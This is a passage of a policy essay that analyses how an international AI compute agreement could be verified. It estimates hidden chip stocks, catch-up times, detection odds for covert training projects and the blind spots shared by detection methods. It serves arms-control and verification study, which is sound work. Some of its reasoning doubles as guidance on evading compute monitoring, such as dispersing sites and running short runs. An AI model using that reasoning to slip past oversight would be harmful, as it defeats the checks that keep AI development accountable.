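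| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Time for one run of 10^26 FLOP | Runs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 14 days | 25 |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 6 days | 63 |
| 0.75%, close to the median | 1.5 million | 2 days | 190 |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 1 day | 350 |

Even at the low end of the range, the project could do enough computation to exceed California's frontier model threshold every two weeks. If the limit is fixed, tracing 98.5% of chips is not enough.

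An operator who obtained the chips would also have to hide their power use. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would draw 600 MW, which would be conspicuous at a single site. The operator could divide them among smaller sites, but this would be more expensive and more people would know about it.

### Whether methods reach the hidden project

The reader who worked out the 2044 date asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do what others were about to do in one, even though every company has to publish its methods. The AI Futures Project replied that compute drives progress and the hidden project has very little of it. The plan also favours growth through chips for this reason, since new methods can spread to a secret laboratory but a lawful data centre's chips can't.

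How convincing this is depends on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A project with 30 times less compute than the leaders had can reach their old level once methods are 30 times more efficient:

years to catch up = log 30 ÷ log g

That takes 3.1 years if g is 3, and 1.5 years if g is 10. Governments would have to hold g to about 1.4 to stretch it to ten years. The paper's long delay is therefore plausible only if restrictions on research work very well, or if most new methods help little without a very large cluster. One commenter takes the second view, estimating that about 90% of progress depends on scale, but a project with 500,000 chips would be large enough to benefit from much of that progress.

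The authors hope that publishing research will itself slow it down, since a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy. Critics answer that researchers like to publish and that being first is still an advantage. Another commenter says one of the authors has accepted that the slowdown must come mostly from regulation.

Davidson also points out that if regulators forbid companies to use some of the published methods, a cheat could adopt all of them at once. Davidson prefers instead to freeze the number of chips and let methods improve slowly, but Forethought concedes that software is likely to leak to covert projects. Better security would help, as would favouring methods that work only on very large clusters, or designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware.

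A sudden discovery in training efficiency would matter more than gradual progress. Critics note that, by some estimates, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of one H100. If someone learned to train AI as efficiently as a brain learns, 500,000 chips would be an enormous amount of compute. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* replies that such leaps are rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That suggests a breakthrough is unlikely in any given year, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the possibility over a decade in which AI systems do much of the research.

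The authors accept that the absolute amount of hidden compute would matter more under a stricter agreement, such as a complete shutdown of AI development in which governments might also dismantle the chip industry. One of them writes that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot under a shutdown. If its methods became 10 to 100 times more efficient over the years, those chips could do what 1 million to 10 million would have done at the start, while everyone else made no progress.

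The commenter who proposed dismantling the industry was less worried. The commenter estimated that most chips wear out within about five years, and a hidden project couldn't buy new ones. If a fifth of its chips failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 would have about 164,000 after five years. The project would also need factories and robots to turn a powerful model into military power, which other countries would see. These problems would hinder a secret bid for world domination, but they wouldn't prevent a forbidden training run, since 164,000 H100s could still perform 10^26 FLOP in 18 days.

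### How long a project has to stay hidden

A detection probability means little without a period of time. Suppose a hidden project has a 10% chance of discovery each month. Then:

chance of discovery within n months = 1 − 0.9^n

This is 27% after three months, 72% after a year and 92% after two years. Whether those are good odds depends on how long the project needs. For a run of 10^26 FLOP:

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Length of the run | Chance of discovery before it ends |
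|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6 days | 2% |
| 29,000 | 100 days | 29% |
| 8,000 | 1 year | 72% |
| 2,900 | 2.7 years | 97% |

The table understates the risk of detection for large clusters relative to small ones, because it gives them all the same monthly risk. A bigger project needs more power, more suppliers and more staff, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know. If the monthly risk rose in proportion to the number of chips, the size of the cluster would make no difference, because twice as many chips would finish in half the time at twice the monthly risk.

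A verifier could also discover a project while its owners collect chips and prepare buildings. If that took a year and the chance of discovery were 10% a month, the verifier would have a 72% chance of discovering the project before the first six-day run began. However, the diversion effort that the AI Futures Project describes starts before the deal, when there are no treaty inspectors. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, observes that the means of enforcement are weakest when the deal begins. If the monthly chance were 2% for the first year and 10% after that, the chance of discovery within two years would be 78%, compared with 92% at a constant 10% a month.

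An average chance of discovery can also mislead when some projects are better hidden than others. If half of all hidden projects are careless, with a 19% monthly chance of discovery, and the other half are careful, with a 1% chance, the average is 10%, as before. After two years, inspectors would find 99% of the careless projects but only 21% of the careful ones, or 60% overall. The projects that survive the first year are mostly the well-hidden ones, so a second year without a discovery is less reassuring than the simple formula implies.

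Working backwards gives the monthly chance a verifier needs. For a 90% chance of discovery before a project finishes, it is:

- 50% a month for a 100-day run
- 17.5% a month for a one-year run
- 1.9% a month for a ten-year project

The last figure explains much of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and its critics. If a hidden project needs ten years, even modest intelligence work will probably expose it. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry thought espionage was more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project. A 1% chance of detection each month adds up to 70% over ten years, but only 3% over a 100-day run.

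A government also needs time to act on what it finds. If it takes 60 days to turn a suspicion into a shutdown, the government can stop a 100-day run only if it discovers the run in the first 40 days. With a 10% chance of detection each month, the chance of discovering it in time is 13%, compared with 29% over the whole run. The nuclear timeliness goals are likewise meant to leave time to respond after detection.

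Davidson worries about much shorter periods. If the deal collapsed or someone secretly broke it at a declared site, the extra chips would speed up AI research by AI systems. Forethought uses an estimate from the group's model that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times faster. On that estimate, progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspections that found a violation within a few days would be too slow. A comment on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time however much compute is available, since nobody can learn from an experiment before it ends. This probably means that a year's progress would take more than a day, but it doesn't give inspectors the months they would need.

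### Combining methods that miss the same things

No single method has to reach these levels alone. If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a project, and they succeed or fail independently:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

In practice, detection methods aren't independent. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's checks all require the two sides to trust the same opening declarations, monitoring hardware and inspectors. For instance, an error in the opening declarations would weaken random chip checks, location checks and chip-hour accounts, because all three start from a list of known chips.

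Suppose that 30% of hidden projects use only chips that never entered the register, and that three methods based on the register miss all of these. To find half of all projects, each method must find 71% of the rest. Their combined chance is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.286^3) ≈ 68%

If the shared blind spot covered half of all projects, the three methods together would find 50%, no more than any one of them alone.

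This affects where a verifier should spend money. Adding a fourth method of the same kind would raise the share of projects detected from 68% to only about 70%. Adding a weaker method that finds 30% of projects whether or not their chips are registered, perhaps through informants, would raise it to 78%. Satellite images and electricity records are also useful because they don't depend on chip registration, although both miss small sites. Methods that tend to find the projects others miss can do even better than independent ones.

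Friedman also objects that many of the systems in Plan A don't exist yet, which is harder to answer with arithmetic. Until someone tests the methods against a team that is trying to hide chips, the individual probabilities and any estimate that combines them are guesses.

### The detection threshold for each goal

A detection threshold needs an amount of compute, a probability of detection and a time limit. A reasonable standard would be a 90% chance of finding, within a year, any cluster that could complete the forbidden work in that year.

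Epoch AI's national project, whose compute it estimates at about 3×10^29 FLOP, is a rough benchmark for a rival at the frontier. However, at the 40% utilisation used here, 27 million H100s running for 100 days perform about 9×10^28 FLOP. The shares in the table are again of 200 million.

| What the regime must catch | Compute | H100s needed for a year | Share of world stock | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
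| A frontier-scale rival | 9×10^28 FLOP | 7.4 million | 3.7% | 9 GW |
| Any run above 10^26 | 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 0.004% | 10 MW |
| Any run above 10^25 | 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 0.0004% | 1 MW |
| Any run above 10^24 | 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.00004% | 0.1 MW |
| Small agentic fine-tuning | 10^23 FLOP | 8 | 0.000004% | 10 kW |

The AI Futures Project's regime would meet the first goal if its estimates are right. The organization expects the regime to miss at most 1.4%, well below the 3.7% needed. Even a rival willing to spend two years would need 1.85%. The margin shrinks as methods improve. If g were 3, a project starting two years later could reach the same capability in a year with about 820,000 chips, which is within the hidden range.

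Catching every run above a fixed limit requires detection hundreds or thousands of times finer. At 10^26 FLOP, the verifier has to find clusters of 8,000 H100s, close to the 10,000 that MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably locate. At 10^25, it has to find clusters of 800, and MIRI is unsure whether agencies can locate clusters that small. A patient operator could use a fifth as many chips for five years, so the verifier would also need to look for smaller clusters, though it would have more time to find them. Satellites and electricity records could not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Enforcement would depend on nearly complete chip registers and on people disclosing hidden runs.

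Searching buildings will not find fine-tuning at 10^23 FLOP, because eight H100s fit in a single server. Outside declared sites, a verifier could do more by controlling who has copies of the models that are good starting points for fine-tuning.

If predictors were exempt, the compute needed to turn one into an agent could fall in any of the lower rows. For a 10^26 FLOP predictor, if this took a third of the original compute, it would occupy about 2,600 H100s for a year, which a good intelligence agency might find. If it took 1%, it would occupy about 80 H100s for a year.
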